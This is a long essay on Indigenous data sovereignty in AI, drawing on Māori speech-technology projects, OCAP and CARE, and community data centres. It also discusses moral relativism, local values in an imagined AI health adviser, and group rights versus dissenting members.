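By then the station had more than twenty years of recordings, including interviews with elders. About 84 percent of the five tribes' members live outside the region, so putting the archive online was the obvious way to reach them. The tribes gave permission, but the station's leaders, Peter-Lucas Jones and Keoni Mahelona, didn't want to give Facebook or YouTube the right to reuse the recordings, so they launched their own platform in 2014. Staff later found that transcribing the archive by hand took too long, and in 2018 a government grant let them start training software to do it.

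The published figures for how much speech they used seem to count different things. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, mentions 3,500 hours of partly labelled audio from native speakers. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, report that the training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000. They work at Te Hiku, and they measure the recogniser by its word error rate:

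WER = (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate is the number of words the software replaced, left out or added, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. Te Hiku's rate fell from 27 to 10 percent on a test set the team built itself. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports an accuracy of 92 percent for te reo and 82 percent for speech that mixes it with English. The two sources roughly agree about te reo, but neither is independent, since NVIDIA made the chips and software that Te Hiku used.

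Te Hiku once held back a model even though its error rate had improved. The new version fixed a fault that lost text when a second person began to speak, but the team's language specialists noticed that it could no longer handle the local accent. Native speakers in the Far North often pronounce "wh" as "h" where others say "f", though the spelling is the same. The new model sometimes turned *whakamua* (forward) into *haka mua*, which is gibberish. The error rate counts this as two errors, one word replaced and one added, and gives them the same weight as any other two.

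The model had also begun to confuse *ko* and *kua*, two words that can start a sentence. The team was willing to release it with that fault, because either word would be grammatical, but not with one that misrepresented how the five tribes speak. The engineers suspected that 930 hours of added English had weakened the link between the "h" sound and the "wh" spelling. They fixed this by adding about 90 hours of speech rich in regional accents and more than 500 hours of artificial mixed-language speech.

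This is the best evidence in the Te Hiku case that community control changes the product. A developer who looked only at error rates would have released the model, which would have served the station's listeners worst.

### What the guardianship licence forbids

Te Hiku describes itself as the guardian (*kaitiaki*) of its recordings, not their owner. It lets others use its tools under licences based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. The terms differ between tools, as Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, its *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* and its licence for the Rongo app show:

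| Tool | Main terms |
|---|---|
| Kaituhi, which transcribes recordings | Nobody may use it to build Māori data sets or language-processing models. Whoever uploads a recording remains its guardian. |
| Papa Reo API, through which other software can use the speech tools | Te Hiku may grant access to people whose intentions fit Māori customs and values. Whoever submits data remains its guardian. |
| Rongo, which teaches pronunciation | Recordings stay on the learner's device unless she shares them. Te Hiku becomes the guardian of those she shares and may use them to improve its models. |

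According to *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024), the Papa Reo licence prohibits using the tools for surveillance, tracking, building collections of Māori text or speech, mining Māori data, or anything else that conflicts with Māori data sovereignty. Anyone who wants access must sign a legally binding agreement not to use them in these ways.

Te Hiku doesn't publish everything as open source because, according to the licences, most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from public tools and data. A large company could turn a free archive of Māori speech into a product within months, while most tribes could do little with it. Te Hiku also says that any benefit from the data should return to the people it came from.

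Te Hiku describes the licences as works in progress that it will change as it sees fit. Anyone who builds a service on Papa Reo therefore depends on Te Hiku, much as a village depends on the company whose model it uses. Unlike the company, Te Hiku answers to five tribes, whose members can object if it changes the terms badly.

### One woman's voice and three iwi

At the University of Waikato, Te Taka Keegan and his student Kingsley Eng built a synthetic voice that reads text aloud in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and teacher, agreed to be its source. The university's *A voice for the future* (2025) reports "thousands" of recorded sentences. IEEE Spectrum's *Māori text to speech model spurns Big Tech's values* (2026) reports that Katipa first read from books, which produced 4.5 hours of audio, and then recorded a list of sentences and rare words that a Māori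 linguist had compiled. After cleaning, the recordings totaled 7 hours and 45 minutes, far less than the hundreds of hours that developers usually recommend.

In te reo, pronunciation can change a word's meaning, as with *keke* (cake) and *kēkē* (armpit). Eng got much better results by giving the model rules about how Māori words sound than by giving it spelling alone. The voice had a word error rate of 6.78 percent. When 68 fluent speakers, some of them Katipa's relatives, tried to tell it from recordings of her, they were right 65 percent of the time, better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. The university's claim that the two are difficult to distinguish is still fair.

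Standard intellectual property rules would make the voice Katipa's. Keegan says that from a Māori perspective it belongs to the collective, because it came down to her from her ancestors and she protects it for her grandchildren. He has not released the model publicly. He wants its guardians to be the three iwi she is connected to (Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa) instead of the university. They were still discussing this in May 2026, so the project is not yet a working example of tribal control.

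An agreement will have to cover disagreements between the guardians, such as when two of the iwi want to license the voice to a navigation company and Katipa or the third iwi doesn't. Who can speak for an iwi is a separate difficulty. There is a strong case for giving Katipa her own veto while she is alive, because a synthetic voice can be made to say things she never said and would not want to say.

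Keegan hopes to use the same approach for large language models, with separate ones for Maniapoto, Tūhoe and other iwi. This will be much harder because a language model needs an enormous amount of text, whereas eight hours of one person's speech can be enough for a voice. Only about 4 percent of New Zealanders speak te reo fluently, and dividing what they have written among iwi would leave very little for each model. Fine-tuning an existing model would need less text, but the iwi would be using a base model that someone else trained, possibly on scraped Māori writing.

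### What OCAP and CARE require

First Nations in Canada drew up their own principles for governing data in 1998, because outsiders often studied them without benefiting them. The principles are known as OCAP, for ownership, control, access and possession. Here is how they might apply to a village's AI health adviser:

| Principle | Meaning | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | A community collectively owns information about itself, as a person owns hers. | The contract states that the adviser's records belong to the village. |
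| Control | The community has authority over every stage, from collecting data to deleting it. | The developer needs the clinic committee's permission to train another model on the records. |
| Access | The community can get data about itself, whoever holds it, and decides who else may. | The committee can obtain the health ministry's figures for the village. |
| Possession | The community physically holds the data, which helps it enforce the other principles. | The records are on a machine that the village or its chosen trustee can disconnect. |

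These are collective rights, and they don't entitle committee members to read women's messages. The committee could control the records through a trusted midwife and see only totals.

A community can benefit from access to data it does not hold. Te Whata, a data platform for Māori tribes, draws mostly on figures from government agencies. Kukutai reports that tribes used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to find neighbourhoods with low Māori vaccination rates, so they could direct their efforts there.

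The CARE principles come from an international network of Indigenous data specialists, who published them in 2019. The letters stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Authority to control overlaps with OCAP, but the other three add duties for whoever uses the data:

- Collective benefit means designing the project so that the community gains from it. A developer who collects a village's speech to improve a product that the village can't afford would fail this test.
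- Responsibility means that those who use the data have to show how they are supporting the people it came from, for example by training local staff to run the system.
- Ethics means putting people's rights and wellbeing first throughout the project, including in later uses that nobody planned at the start.

At a Montréal conference covered in BetaKit's *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI*, Krystal Tsosie, a geneticist and member of the Navajo Nation, said that companies often develop health products from Indigenous people's data, then charge more than those communities can pay, so the communities don't share in the benefit. She wants communities to set the research questions and to keep samples and data on ancestral land.

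### A server room and a WhatsApp group

Wiikwemkoong, a First Nation of about 4,000 people in Ontario, is taking physical possession of its data. AP's *A First Nation community in Canada is using a data center* describes a facility the size of a single-car garage, with four racks of servers. The community lost some digital records in a flood in 2022, and it is moving its information there from a Microsoft data centre in Toronto. The servers hold health data, official documents and videos of people speaking their Anishinaabe language. The chief would not say how much the community is spending, so other communities can't easily judge whether they could afford the same.

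The data centre could store data for an AI system, though it is not one itself. It has also made other technology possible. Wiikwemkoong has installed 700 surveillance cameras, roughly one for every six residents, and bought a fleet of drones, which it uses to find missing people and watch for crime and forest fires. The chief acknowledged "a little bit of resistance" from residents worried about privacy. Holding footage locally protects the community from outsiders, but it doesn't help residents who don't want their own government to film them.

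*Vavanagi* (Olewale, Merx and Vylomova, 2026) describes a platform for collecting translations between English and Hula, a language of Papua New Guinea with about 10,000 speakers. It began in a WhatsApp group where members were discussing whether AI could speed up Bible translation. A member with some technical background built the platform using AI coding tools, and the technology has cost less than $20. So far, 77 translators have produced 12,124 pairs of sentences, which four reviewers check. Hula people in the cities contribute to a fund that pays translators in the village 0.10 kina (a few US cents) per sentence.

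Olewale and colleagues rate language projects on a five-level scale, according to who started the project, who designed it, who runs it and who governs the data. The scale runs from level 1, where outsiders consult the community, to level 5, where the community does everything itself. They put Vavanagi at level 5. This seems fair on their criteria, although they are rating their own project and two of the three work at the University of Melbourne.

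Vavanagi is weaker by OCAP's criteria because the community owns and controls its data but does not possess it. The data is in Firebase, a cloud service run by Google. Wiikwemkoong has possession, but at a price that a WhatsApp group could probably never afford. Firebase may be good enough for sentences that the translators would happily show to anyone, as long as someone keeps a copy, but it would be a poor place for sacred stories.

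### Leaving speech unrecorded

When software can't recognise a language, most speech technology researchers treat that as a problem to solve. Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026), in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, argue that deciding which kinds of speech a system supports amounts to setting language policy. They cite error rates of 5 percent for Standard American English and 35 percent for African American Language. People whom a system misunderstands may struggle to use public services that depend on it.

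If supporting a language is a policy, the community should be able to decide against it. A speech recogniser that helps a grandmother dictate a message can also help an employer or the police search recorded calls in her language. Te Hiku's ban on surveillance covers only those who sign its agreement. A community that fears surveillance more than it wants dictation might reasonably prefer that no recogniser existed.

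A community can also refuse to let AI systems use particular material. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori data specialist, led work on a specification with 80 mandatory requirements for AI developers. According to Te Ao Māori News' *New Māori data sovereignty framework aims to protect data in AI systems* (2026), it divides Māori data into three classes. Developers may use *noa* data in an AI system, but they must consult the guardians of *tapu* data before using it. *Rāhui* data is too sacred for any AI system and must stay offline. The specification is still in its early stages, and applying it will take judgement. An elder might mention a recipe, a family tree and a burial place in one recording, and someone who understands the material would have to divide it up.

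A community can refuse consent at several points, and earlier refusals are easier to enforce. If a ceremony is never recorded, there is no recording to leak. A tape in a locked cupboard is fairly safe, but nobody can control a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

Refusing too early also has a downside. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* acknowledges that people who withhold knowledge to protect it may also keep it from their own descendants. If the last fluent speaker of a dialect dies unrecorded, nobody can reverse the refusal either. When a speaker is willing but her community is undecided, the best course is usually to record her and keep the recording offline, so that her grandchildren can decide whether to train an AI system on it.

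### What ownership can't protect

Companies have already taken much of the data that communities want to protect. IEEE Spectrum reports that ChatGPT and Claude write fluently in standard te reo after training on Māori text and audio that companies scraped without permission. A licence can't remove that material from a trained model, and it doesn't bind a company that never agreed to it. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy. Copyright often doesn't help either. *TK Licenses*, by Local Contexts, an organisation that develops licences and labels for Indigenous heritage, explains that its partner communities' immediate concern was material whose copyright they did not hold. The organisation's labels show users what a community expects, but they have no legal force.

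Māori organisers are trying to keep companies from getting more of their data and to recover copies of data already held elsewhere. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Te Ao Māori News, 2026) reports that the technologist Amber Craig and others at Papawai Marae, a Māori meeting place, are planning how to bring back data about their land and water and host it there. A trust set up by tribal leaders has launched a storage network called Te Pā Tūwatawata, which encrypts files so that only the group that submitted them has the keys (RNZ, *Māori-owned data storage network hailed as a significant step towards data sovereignty*, 2026). This could work well for unpublished archives, which are probably also the best record of regional dialects, but it can't protect clips that relatives have already posted on Facebook.

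Enforcing a licence also costs money. Te Hiku would have to discover that someone had broken the terms, which is hard when developers don't publish their training data, and then pay lawyers to pursue a company that might be thousands of times its size. Te Hiku says in *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) that its team is too small even to answer every request about its work. A tool that runs on Te Hiku's own servers is easier to protect, because Te Hiku doesn't have to go to court to cut off a user who breaks the terms. This is a good reason for communities to host their systems instead of distributing copies.

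Hosting needs hardware, though, and outsiders often provide it. Te Hiku bought its main computer at half price and has relied on government grants. Google paid for much of the Waikato work with an unsolicited gift, and a New Zealand company donated a year of web hosting and computing for the voice. Keegan says Google attached no conditions and claimed no ownership, but he also says Māori can't rely on a large international company to save their language.

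One-off help creates less dependence than continuing help. A company can't easily take back a computer it has sold or a grant that someone has spent, but it can stop hosting a system for free. The Waikato voice is fairly safe because its software can run offline on an ordinary machine. A large language model would be much more vulnerable, since running one for thousands of users costs money every day.

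Closed data can also slow down other people who speak the same language. Read literally, the Kaituhi licence prevents another iwi from using the tool to prepare its own archive for training a speech recogniser, unless Te Hiku makes an exception. If several iwi each keep 500 hours of recordings to themselves, none may have enough for a good model, though together they would. Both Māori projects also benefited from software that other people had published openly.

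Te Hiku gives priority to requests from Indigenous communities, so another iwi would have a better chance of an exception than a technology company. Keegan offers to help other iwi follow his method, which lets them learn from the project without getting Katipa's voice. Speech is also more personal than software, so someone can use open-source tools and still keep her grandmother's recordings private without contradiction. *Kaitiakitanga Māori Data Sovereignty Licences* (Taiuru, 2021) adapts Te Hiku's licence to make it more open. Its versions let people use and share data freely as long as they keep the licence attached and don't sell the data or use it commercially. This would help a school or a neighbouring tribe, but it would also stop a Māori-owned business from charging for an app.

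Iwi could reasonably compromise by pooling everyday speech, such as weather reports and football commentary, under a shared licence and keeping sensitive recordings separate. Engineers need many examples of how people pronounce common words, and most of these can come from speech that nobody considers sacred.

### Control is easier to show than benefit

There is good evidence that several of these communities control their data, but much less that the resulting systems have helped them. Te Hiku's error rates show that its software can transcribe te reo, which should make the archive easier to search. They don't show that more people speak the language as a result. The Waikato listening test measured realism. Eight of Vavanagi's translators gave it an above-average usability score of 73.4 out of 100, but nobody has yet trained a model on their work.

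A community can also benefit from a system it doesn't control. Google built a new voice for its maps in New Zealand to pronounce Māori place names correctly. According to Google's *Maps has an authentic new voice in New Zealand*, the Māori Language Commission advised on pronunciation and became the first guardian of the Māori word list. The voice is still Google's, but it could bring correct pronunciation to far more people than a tribal app would reach.

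Outside systems can help a community but also cause losses that are easy to miss. In Te Ao Māori News' *Rangatahi voices at the forefront of Aotearoa’s first Indigenous Tech Summit* (2026), Sakura Kawakami Potaka-Dewes warns that large companies' models reduce the dialects of different iwi to one standard form. A learner in the Far North might become fluent with ChatGPT's help and still not sound like her great-grandparents, which would be only a partial success for the elders who met in 2013.

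Communities also have a claim to control their AI systems and data even if that control doesn't produce better results. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples recognises their right to control their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, and New Zealand's Human Rights Commission, in *AI and Digital Technologies*, calls Māori data sovereignty foundational to any national approach to AI. People don't usually lose the right to run their own affairs because someone else could run them more efficiently. But a tribe still needs evidence of results to decide how to spend its money, such as whether a speech recogniser or three more language teachers would produce more speakers. Te Hiku could help answer that by tracking how many children in the Far North speak the local dialect and how many of them learned any of it from the archive.

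## Does serving local values require moral relativism?

People who want AI systems to follow local values are often told that they must be moral relativists. Moral relativism holds that a claim such as "lying is wrong" is true or false only by the standards of some culture, and that no culture's standards are correct for everyone. Some supporters of cultural AI seem to accept relativism, and some critics reject cultural AI because they reject relativism. Both groups assume that serving local values requires relativism.

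### From disagreement to the local code

The argument that connects them has three steps:

1. Cultures disagree about what is morally right.
2. Therefore no moral code is correct for everyone.
3. Therefore an AI system should follow the moral code of the culture it works in.

The University of Washington team's 2023 preprint, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, came close to this argument. It started from cultures' "different definitions of morality" and concluded that an AI agent should acquire the moral codes of the community it operates in. The 2025 article by Oliveira and colleagues calls a universal code "challenging" rather than "difficult or even impossible", says only that an AI system could learn local values, and drops "moral machines" from the title. Even the preprint may have meant only that nobody could write a universal code down. An engineer can find it impossible to write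 complete rules for good driving and still believe that some driving is bad.

The preprint also describes altruism as "desirable in all cultures". In the team's cooking game, two groups differed in how often they shared onions. Both may well have valued sharing, so this difference of degree is little evidence that they had different moral codes.

Disagreement doesn't show that nobody is right. In the 1840s, the Viennese doctor Ignaz Semmelweis found that far fewer mothers died of childbed fever when doctors disinfected their hands. Much of the profession rejected his findings for decades, even though he was right about the hand-washing.

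A relativist can reply that evidence eventually settled that dispute, whereas moral disputes go on. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, argue that some disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that people's different ways of life explain their different moral codes better than the idea that some cultures see moral facts less clearly. These are serious reasons to doubt that there is one correct code, but they don't prove it. Moral disagreement can also persist because people resist good arguments that threaten their money or status, as slaveholders did.

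Some moral disagreements are about facts. Two villages might both think parents must protect an unborn child. One might keep early pregnancies quiet because people there believe talking about them brings misfortune, while the other might announce them so that neighbours will take over the heavy work.

Even if no moral code is correct for everyone, it doesn't follow that an AI system should obey the local one. In *Morality* (1972), the philosopher Bernard Williams examined a popular form of relativism, the view that "right" can only mean "right for a given society" and that it is therefore wrong to condemn or interfere with another society's values. He pointed out that the premise doesn't allow this sense of "wrong", because the conclusion is a rule for how all societies should treat one another. "An AI system should follow the local code" has the same problem if it is meant as a rule for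 every developer.

Many communities want their own AI systems because they believe companies have no right to impose values on them. Moral relativism weakens this complaint. If the only moral standards are those of particular cultures, a company from a culture that believes in spreading its standards acts rightly by that culture's standards when it overrides a village's modesty norms. The village can reply only that the company is acting wrongly by the village's standards.

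A careful relativist could say instead, "By our standards, we should respect the village's code." This is consistent, but the argument now depends on a standard of respect. Someone who thinks everyone ought to accept that standard can reach the same conclusion without relativism.

The three-step argument also has consequences that few supporters of local AI want. If the village's code requires the clinic to turn away families whose trade people consider unclean, the AI health adviser would have to turn them away. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system could learn a group's prejudices, and they suggest filters to block behaviour that is discriminatory, illegal or contrary to the principles of the society where the system operates. A filter based only on that society's principles would let through any prejudice those principles allow, so a filter against discrimination may need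 a standard from outside that society.

### Self-rule and humility

A better reason to follow local values is that peoples are entitled to run their own affairs, even if outsiders could run them better. This is a universal moral claim, since every people has the same right. That right entitles the village to ask the adviser to promote the clinic committee's target, speak in the local manner or stay out altogether.

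The village's right to self-determination doesn't let it make the adviser promote its target in the next village, whose people have the same right. Self-determination gives much less guidance on how a community may treat its own members, because they also have a claim to run their own lives.

Humility is another reason. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, because people in the past accepted serious injustices and we may be making similar mistakes. Oliveira and colleagues also call for "some intellectual humility", since people find it hard to appreciate the values of other cultures. Simple relativism is hard to reconcile with this humility, because if "right" just means "right by our culture's standards", a whole culture can hardly be wrong about its most basic values.

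A community can appeal to humility when it asks a company to treat its defaults on family duty or frankness as opinions that could be mistaken. But the community could be mistaken too, so humility is also a reason against requests that would make errors hard to discover, such as telling the adviser never to mention that other villages do things differently. A company can be humble without doubting everything equally. It can be unsure whether adult children should live with their parents and quite sure that poisoning a well is wrong.

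### Thin and thick morality

In *Thick and Thin* (1994), the political philosopher Michael Walzer recalls watching demonstrators in Prague on television in 1989. Some carried signs that said "Truth" or "Justice", and he understood at once what they wanted, which included an end to official lies and arbitrary arrests. He also expected them to later design a health care system that suited their own history and culture, without asking the rest of the world to agree with it.

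Walzer calls the part of morality that he shared with the marchers "thin". It includes prohibitions on murder, torture and tyranny. A "thick" morality is a community's full set of ideas about matters such as duty, honour and piety. In Walzer's view, people grow up with a thick morality, rather than building one by adding local detail to thin principles. They discover, often during a crisis, how much of it they share with others.

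On this view, the village can ask the adviser to follow its thick norms about who should accompany a woman to the clinic, how to talk about her body and what relatives owe her after the birth. It can't ask the adviser to help with anything thin morality rules out, such as frightening patients into paying bribes.

Leibo and colleagues use Walzer's distinction but doubt that developers can write thin principles for an AI system. They argue that people can't tell from within their own culture which of their convictions others share, and that attempts to write neutral principles bring in local assumptions. Even "avoid harm" can depend on such assumptions, since telling a neighbour about a pregnancy could be a betrayal in one village and a kindness in another. This objection is strong against a list that one company's staff write on their own, but weaker against a short list that people from many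 cultures have discussed, because they can tell one another where they disagree.

### Duties that depend on role

Varshney (2023), in *Decolonial AI Alignment*, draws a related distinction from Hindu moral thought between *sādhāraṇa-dharma*, the duties common to everyone, such as telling the truth and not harming living beings, and *viśeṣa-dharma*, the duties that depend on a person's position, skills, relationships and circumstances. In Varshney's examples, a soldier can believe in not harming others and still kill enemy soldiers in battle, and a doctor can believe in honesty and still lie to a patient to prevent shock.

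Varshney, a researcher at IBM, objects to what he calls moral absolutism, in which a powerful company treats its own, usually Western, ethics as correct everywhere. He compares such companies to colonial powers. He wants application developers to be free to adapt models to their communities' values at an affordable cost. He also wants AI systems to learn values from stories, painting and dance, because many traditions don't express morality mainly as commands. In his proposed system, software would choose from a library of small adapters to suit the situation.

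He gives a weak answer to the charge of relativism. He mentions the worry that too little absolutism could leave AI systems with no notion of right and wrong, cites an argument that the extra risk from models with few controls is negligible, and calls such worries paternalistic. The common duties in his framework offer a better answer, because they stay the same even though other duties can vary with role. In a footnote, he names Bernard Williams as an exception to Western ethics' search for universal theories. Williams fits that description, since he rejected both simple relativism and the idea that one theory could settle every moral question.

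Duties based on role can also protect hierarchies. Varshney acknowledges critics who point to the oppression of Dalits, groups below the traditional caste hierarchy, and he cites a reply that people can now separate Hinduism from caste. He also retells the story of Ekalavya, a tribal youth whom a royal archery instructor refuses to teach. Ekalavya teaches himself in front of a statue of the instructor and becomes the best archer in the world. The instructor then demands his right thumb in return, and Ekalavya cuts it off. Varshney uses the story to warn that communities can give up too much for access to AI. The story also shows how someone can cruelly exploit the duty a student owes a teacher.

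The most defensible version of this view lets the village ask the adviser to behave as a good local midwife would, even if city hospital staff would behave differently. Any exception to a common duty needs a reason that comes from the work itself, as the soldier's does, so a midwife can't refuse to help a family because of its low rank.

### Fair terms among people who disagree

Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, looks for principles that people with different values could accept as fair, rather than for the true moral theory. He argues that even if someone found the true theory, reasonable people would continue to disagree, and building it into powerful AI systems would impose it on those who weren't convinced. People can accept the same principle for different reasons, which the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. For example, one person may oppose torture because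 life is sacred, and another because banning it makes everyone safer.

Gabriel considers letting AI systems follow the principles of justice of the society they operate in. He thinks this would avoid much of the problem of imposed values. But some societies widely support oppressive practices, and he argues that only "a naive form of cultural relativism" would permit them all. Decent groups with different moralities also come into conflict. And AI, like the internet, may be hard to divide into national versions.

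He therefore looks for principles with support across the world, and human rights are his leading candidate. He cites work that finds justifications for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But protection from violence, which has wide support, gives an AI system little guidance about what to do. Rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance but have less support.

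Varshney is more suspicious of human rights. He notes that the constitution of Anthropic's Claude drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which he considers another case of moral universalism with a colonial side. If many communities agreed with him, the consensus Gabriel hopes for would not exist. Gabriel warns that it may be too early to speak of a consensus on AI ethics. He cites a review of 84 documents that found broad agreement on five principles, including transparency and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what they meant. Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia were underrepresented among the documents.

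Gabriel also discusses Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing their own moral beliefs or place in society. If the villagers chose the adviser's rules this way, any of them might turn out to be the committee's chair, a frightened nineteen-year-old or a member of a despised family. They would probably accept an adviser that refers to pregnancy indirectly until a woman speaks plainly, because this does little harm to anyone, but reject one that turns families away, because theirs might be among them.

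This approach would let a community ask for whatever the people affected could accept as fair, but forbid oppressive requests even if most members supported them. In his later work, Gabriel pays more attention to who chooses the principles and how. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), he and Geoff Keeling argue that AI should follow principles that come from fair processes, and that these principles can vary with context. Gabriel thinks the usual aim of making AI "helpful, honest and harmless" gives too little guidance in settings that involve many parties. In an essay on AI and justice, he argues that AI systems in important public roles must support citizens' rights and give particular attention to their effects on the worst-off. The clinic committee could then choose the adviser's manner and its target, but not a booking rule that left the poorest women with the worst care.

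Fair processes are hard to build. MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) summarises an argument by the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov about crowdsourcing, reinforcement learning from human feedback and constitutional AI. They argue that when people reasonably disagree, none of these methods gives enough reason to think a controversial answer is correct, or enough political legitimacy for an AI system to give it. A community's own model could have the same problem, though a committee that villagers can vote out has a better claim to legitimacy than anonymous raters paid by a company.

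### A relativism with limits

David Wong defends a much stronger form of relativism than the three-step argument. In *Natural Moralities* (2006), he argues that more than one morality is true, but that many are false. He thinks people developed morality to help them cooperate and to bring order to their own conflicting desires. Human nature limits which moralities can do this. For example, an adequate morality needs norms of reciprocity, because people tend to stop helping those who never help them. It must also be justifiable to the people who live under it without relying on falsehoods.

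Within these limits, some moralities give priority to individual rights and others to relationships and community, and Wong thinks neither kind has to be mistaken. People who understand why others rank these values differently can feel what he calls "moral ambivalence". They may keep their own ranking but become less confident that it is the only correct one.

Wong can also answer Williams's objection, because he doesn't derive tolerance from relativism alone. He argues that an adequate morality includes a value he calls accommodation, a willingness to maintain good relationships with people despite serious moral disagreement. Such disagreement is common even within a single culture, so any community needs a way to live with it.

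On Wong's view, a village that puts relationships first could ask the adviser to treat pregnancy as a family matter and remind a woman of what she and her mother-in-law owe each other. An outsider could dislike this but could not show that it was a moral error. But the village could not justify turning families away by claiming that their touch pollutes the clinic, because that claim is false.

Some philosophers may think Wong's limits are so extensive that he has described a universal morality with several permissible versions. Whether they are right makes little difference to the adviser, because Wong and a universalist who allows for plenty of local variation would approve most of the same requests.

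### Living together without agreeing

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind but who write in a personal capacity, don't expect people to agree on values. They reject the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would end up with the same ethics, which they call the "Axiom of Rational Convergence". They prefer the philosopher Richard Rorty's picture of moral progress as sewing together a large quilt of many colours.

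On this view, groups that disagree deeply can still live together by following workable conventions. Drivers with different destinations follow the same traffic laws, and someone who loses a court case may accept the ruling because they accept the court. An AI system should likewise learn what is appropriate where it operates. Leibo and colleagues want AI systems to get more information about their surroundings and keep learning from people's approval and disapproval. They also want communities to shape the norms of the systems they use, and they want users, developers, platforms and regulators to share authority over AI.

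Leibo and colleagues deny that they are relativists and call their position "pragmatism in the face of value pluralism". Yet on questions of fact they go further than many relativists, because they think standards of evidence depend on culture as much as other norms do. This view would be dangerous in a health adviser if it meant that a village's customs could decide whether heavy bleeding is an emergency. But Leibo and colleagues also distinguish disagreements that better information might resolve from those that arise from incompatible values, and a health adviser would need to do the same.

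A community could ask for a great deal under this approach, as long as it respected the paper's "broader societal constraints" and left the base model's fundamental safety rules in place. It could not use AI to gain overwhelming power over other groups, or in ways likely to set off violent conflict.

However, a peaceful society can be unjust. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that coercion, the self-interest of powerful people and habit can keep a society stable. If the despised families have learned to stay away from the clinic, turning them away might cause no conflict. A national law against discrimination could still forbid it, but someone would first have to argue for that law on grounds other than stability. When Leibo and colleagues ask "How can we live together?", they also assume a thin universal value, that people everywhere have good reason to want to live together.

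### Who hears bad news first

Most of these approaches would let the adviser hint at a pregnancy, and most give some reason not to turn families away, so the choice between them often matters little. It matters more if, for example, a scan suggests a serious problem with a baby. The committee wants the adviser to tell the woman that all is well and to inform her mother-in-law, who will choose when to tell her. Many people in the village think this is kind.

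A simple relativist would follow the village's code. Varshney's example of the doctor suggests that the lie could be acceptable if it really protected the woman. Wong might allow a community to value the family's role above a woman's right to be told first, but he would ask whether the reasons for the custom are true. If women who hear bad news late suffer more, the custom loses its justification. Self-determination gives the committee some say over how the clinic works, but it isn't clear that this extends to what a woman may know about her own pregnancy. Behind the veil of ignorance, people would disagree about whether they would want to hear at once or have a relative hear first, but nearly all would want to choose for themselves.

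The adviser could therefore ask every woman at her first visit how she would like to receive bad news. The company could require the adviser to ask, and the committee could decide how to word the question and what to do if a woman has no preference. This would respect the custom for women who want it, without requiring anyone to settle whether relativism is true. The adviser should ask when the woman is alone, because she may give the answer her mother-in-law wants if her mother-in-law is in the room.

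## What is owed to dissenting members and to outsiders?

Asking each woman how she wants to hear bad news respects a custom without forcing it on anyone. But community leaders sometimes want a custom to bind members who would choose otherwise, or want something that affects people outside the community. Suppose the village council has an AI assistant that speaks the local language and runs on a company's model. The council makes three requests:

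- Keep recordings of sacred burial songs from outsiders.
- If a young woman asks how to refuse a marriage her parents have arranged, don't tell her.
- Write verses expressing contempt for the people of the next valley.

Political philosophers have debated for decades what minority cultures can demand from the state. Many now worry about "internal minorities", the members of a community who have less power or reject some of its norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* (2010, revised 2024) lists religious dissenters, sexual minorities, women and children as examples.

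### Protecting a group and restricting its members

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka, the best-known liberal defender of minority rights, values cultures for what they do for individuals. A culture gives people meaningful options, and their self-respect depends partly on how others treat their culture. The state already supports the majority's culture by using its language and observing its holidays. Members of a minority didn't choose their disadvantage, so Kymlicka thinks the majority should help correct it. He would give the strongest rights to peoples absorbed into a larger state, usually by force, and weaker ones to immigrants.

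Individual rights alone don't protect such peoples. *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice* (Kymlicka, 1998) describes how a state can move settlers into a minority's homeland until they outvote it, without taking away any member's civil rights. The settlers can even appeal to their own right to move freely within the country. Minorities have therefore asked for reserved land, or for a rule that newcomers must live there for a long time before they can vote. Critics call such demands illiberal, but Kymlicka replies that Western majorities limit immigration for the same reason.

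He accepts some group rights and rejects others. "External protections" are claims against outsiders that make a group less vulnerable to the larger society's economic and political power, such as a ban on outsiders buying village land. "Internal restrictions" are claims against the group's own members, such as a ban on villagers changing their religion.

The main reply is that one rule can both protect a group and disadvantage some of its members. Janet Halley's *Culture Constrains* discusses the Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American tribe that accepted the children of men who married outsiders but not the children of women who did. The power to choose its own members protects a tribe from outside control, but here it also put the tribe's women at a disadvantage. A liberal could grant this power on condition that the tribe accept a bill of rights, though the tribe might see the condition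 as more outside control.

### What happens at home

Susan Moller Okin (1998), in *Feminism and Multiculturalism*, argues that group rights can entrench the subordination of women. She holds that most cultures are very concerned with controlling women, and that the authority groups most want is often over marriage, divorce, custody and inheritance. She cites a survey of minority customs in English law in which almost all the court cases came from women or girls who said their group's practices violated their rights.

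Kymlicka rejects internal restrictions, but Okin thinks he and other defenders of group rights overlook how informal these restrictions often are. Even where a group has no written rule against girls studying, families may teach them at home that their brothers' education matters more. A group that looks liberal in public may therefore treat women very unequally in private.

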